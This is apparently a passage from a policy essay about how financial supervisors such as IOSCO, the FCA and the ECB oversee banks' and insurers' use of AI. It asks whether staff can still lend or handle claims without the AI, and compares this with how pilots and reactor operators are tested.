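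IOSCO's next step is to review what firms do in practice. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) lists the review's subjects as governance, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting, which do not include staff skill.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it will not write rules specifically for AI. On 19 October 2026 it instead published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its testing schemes. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance's three main subjects are the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The guidance also warns of overreliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about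 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to have their evidence ready. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement over failings that the FCA found at more than 200 firms. The examples help firms that want to improve, but they also show other firms what good paperwork looks like. Their value therefore depends on whether the FCA asks for results, such as the outcome of a seeded-error test, or accepts a description of the process.

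The FCA also works with firms that are trying out AI, through a scheme called AI Live Testing. In 2025 it planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised a public evaluation after roughly a year. The scheme brings a supervisor much closer to a working system than a questionnaire does. But those groups would include only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of firms the FCA supervises, and the scheme is about introducing AI safely, which is a different skill from working without it.

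ECB inspectors investigate a large euro-area bank's own credit models before the bank may use them to calculate capital. The ECB's guide to inspections lists interviews, samples of individual cases, tests of the model and walk-throughs, in which inspectors follow a case through the bank to see whether staff do what the procedures describe. In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The ECB expects banks to be able to explain such models adequately, and the models to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

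Supervisors do observe people at work through walk-throughs and case samples, but mainly to find out whether the model and the process around it are sound. These checks don't measure how well an officer lends when the model is off. The capital rules even slightly discourage lending without the model. A bank must show that its ratings play an essential role in approving credit, so inspectors who see officers ignoring the model may reasonably conclude that the bank doesn't trust it.

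UK supervisors come closest to testing whether a service can continue. Since 31 March 2025, UK rules have required banks, insurers and many other financial firms to be able to keep any disruption to their important services within an impact tolerance, which is the longest a disruption can last before the harm becomes intolerable. Each firm sets its own tolerance, tests itself against severe but plausible events, and writes a self-assessment that its board approves and supervisors can ask to see.

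An impact tolerance applies to the service, regardless of how the firm provides it. A bank that switches to a second model within an hour meets the tolerance, even if none of its staff can assess a loan themselves. If the plan relies on manual work, the type of test matters. An insurer's plan may assume that each reviewer can still handle 12 urgent claims a day, and only a live exercise would show that they now manage eight.

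The scenarios also have to include the loss of the AI. The FSB draft describes a UK group of firms and authorities that maintains a library of scenarios for such tests and added AI to it in 2026. In the draft's example, a criminal uses AI to get past a firm's controls and create false staff accounts. This is sensible to rehearse, but it tests the firm's defences against someone else's AI rather than its ability to work without its own.

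| Practice | What it mainly examines | Does it measure staff skill? |
|---|---|---|
| IOSCO toolkit | Answers, documents and records | No, though an examiner could add a test |
| FCA good and poor practice | A firm's practices and the evidence it supplies | Only if the firm or the FCA tests it |
| ECB model inspections | The model, its data and how staff use it | Partly, through case samples and walk-throughs |
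| UK impact tolerances | Whether a service survives a disruption | Only if the plan relies on staff and the test is live |

### How pilots and reactor operators prove their skill

EU airline pilots must pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, that covers normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. Once a year an examiner also watches them on an ordinary flight. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand, after years of concern that automation was eroding the skill.

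American nuclear regulation requires reactor operators to take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. In the simulator, examiners give a crew a sequence of faults and watch what each person does. Operators who fail can't return to the controls until they have retrained and passed. All operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty alone.

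The power company normally writes and runs the requalification tests, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission check a sample of them. Many airline examiners likewise work for the airline whose pilots they test. Having employers test their own staff makes it affordable to examine thousands of people, but it creates some conflict of interest.

When examinations are regular, people learn the examination. In 2013 Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested airline pilots on emergencies that their training covered. The pilots responded well when an emergency arrived in the familiar form, but their responses were slower and varied much more when the same emergency came as a surprise. A bank that used the same 20 old files every year would be testing its officers' memory of those files.

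### What would work for a loan officer or claims handler

The general design would transfer easily. Each officer takes the test alone, at fixed intervals, with realistic cases and the AI off, and anyone who fails stops reviewing AI outputs until they have practised. The examiner shouldn't be the officer's own manager, because a manager with a backlog to clear has a reason to pass them. The supervisor would check how the institution runs the tests and would seldom test officers itself.

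A loan officer's test is harder to mark than a pilot's. An examiner can see whether a pilot kept the aircraft under control, but a loan that defaulted may have been a reasonable risk. If an officer approves an applicant with a 5 percent chance of default, the examiner can't mark that decision wrong just because the applicant defaulted. The examiner could fairly mark the parts of the test that have a right answer, such as whether the officer found missing income, noticed a forged payslip and applied the lending rules. To assess judgement, the bank could compare the officer's risk estimates for a large batch of old loans with what happened to them.

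Claims handlers are easier to test because the right answer is often clear from the policy, such as whether it covers flood damage to a garage. A test of 20 claims could include several in which the AI cites a real clause that doesn't apply.

The cost may be easier to justify than it looks, since two half-day examinations a year take about 0.5 percent of an officer's working time. Setting and marking good cases would cost more, although lenders could share a set as long as nobody published it. Applying the full scheme to everyone who handles an AI output would still be excessive, because most lending errors harm one household and leave time for an appeal, whereas an error in a cockpit can kill hundreds of people in a minute. A bank could reasonably examine the core group it counts on in an emergency and rely on seeded errors for everyone else.

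There is also less evidence that these examinations work than their long history suggests. Airline crashes are rare for many reasons, and nobody can measure the effect of the checks by running an airline without them. The airline pilots in Casner's 2014 experiment were checked regularly and still had trouble navigating without the automation. A test protects the skills it covers, so a bank has to decide first which skills it needs.

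### The supervisors' own limits

Testing people takes many more examiners than reading documents. Suppose a supervisor has 20 AI specialists who each work 220 days a year, and a full test of one system takes three of them two weeks, or 30 working days in total. They can test about 147 systems a year. If the supervisor oversees 500 firms with three important AI systems each, it can test each system only about once every ten years, and the firm will have replaced the system several times between tests. With the same staff, supervisors can have systems tested more often only if firms run the tests and supervisors check a sample, as nuclear inspectors do.

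Supervisors also need staff who know how to assess a loan, as well as understand AI, to judge whether an officer's unaided decision was sound. They recruit many people with lending expertise from banks, so if banks stop producing experienced lenders, supervisors will run short of them too.

Supervisors often lack data as well. IOSCO's survey of its members found that they survey firms infrequently, although doing so can reveal which firms depend on the same supplier. Only a few members had tools for real-time monitoring. Most collect information through regular reports, inspections and conversations with firms. Few of these sources would contain an override log unless the supervisor asked for one, and logs from different firms are hard to compare if each firm defines an override differently.

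Supervisors have even less access to vendors. Nathanail insisted that the financial firm remains responsible, whatever its contract with a model provider says. This gives the firm a reason to ask hard questions, but it also means that the supervisor usually gets its information about the vendor from the firm. The EU goes further and lets its financial authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business is developing AI models. An examiner who wants to know why a bank's language model changed may have to rely on the vendor's release notes, just as the bank does.

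Supervisors are adopting AI themselves. Most IOSCO members that answered its survey were not using AI for monitoring, but a few used it to look for anomalies in market data and company filings, and the number of members using AI seems to be growing. In *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, Davis (2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. IOSCO has set up a forum where its members can share such tools and perhaps build some together. According to LawFuel, an FCA speech in October described the authority as becoming an "agentic regulator".

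Supervisors have good reasons to use AI in these tests. It could read a million lines of an override log and pick out an officer who approves every case in four seconds, which no team of examiners would find by hand. Nathanail said that securities regulators "will never out-innovate the market". A supervisor that refused such tools would fall further behind. Central Banking's *AI 'toys' must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) describes the difficulty of staying agile while keeping data and governance strong.

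A supervisor's examiners can lose their skills in the same way as a bank's loan officers. If a model summarises every fallback plan and ranks the banks by risk, junior examiners may never learn to recognise a bad plan by reading one. The bank may also have used a language model to write the plan. If both models come from the same developer, the supervisor's model may rate the plan highly because it resembles what that model would generate, although no one at the bank or the supervisor has thought about how the bank would lend under it.

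Supervisors could test themselves with the methods they apply to banks. A senior examiner could plant a fallback plan with a fatal flaw, such as a backup model that runs in the same data centre as the main model, and see whether colleagues who work from AI summaries notice. Supervisors could also review some banks each year without AI and compare the findings with those from AI-assisted reviews. National audit offices, which already examine supervisors' performance, could ask for the results.
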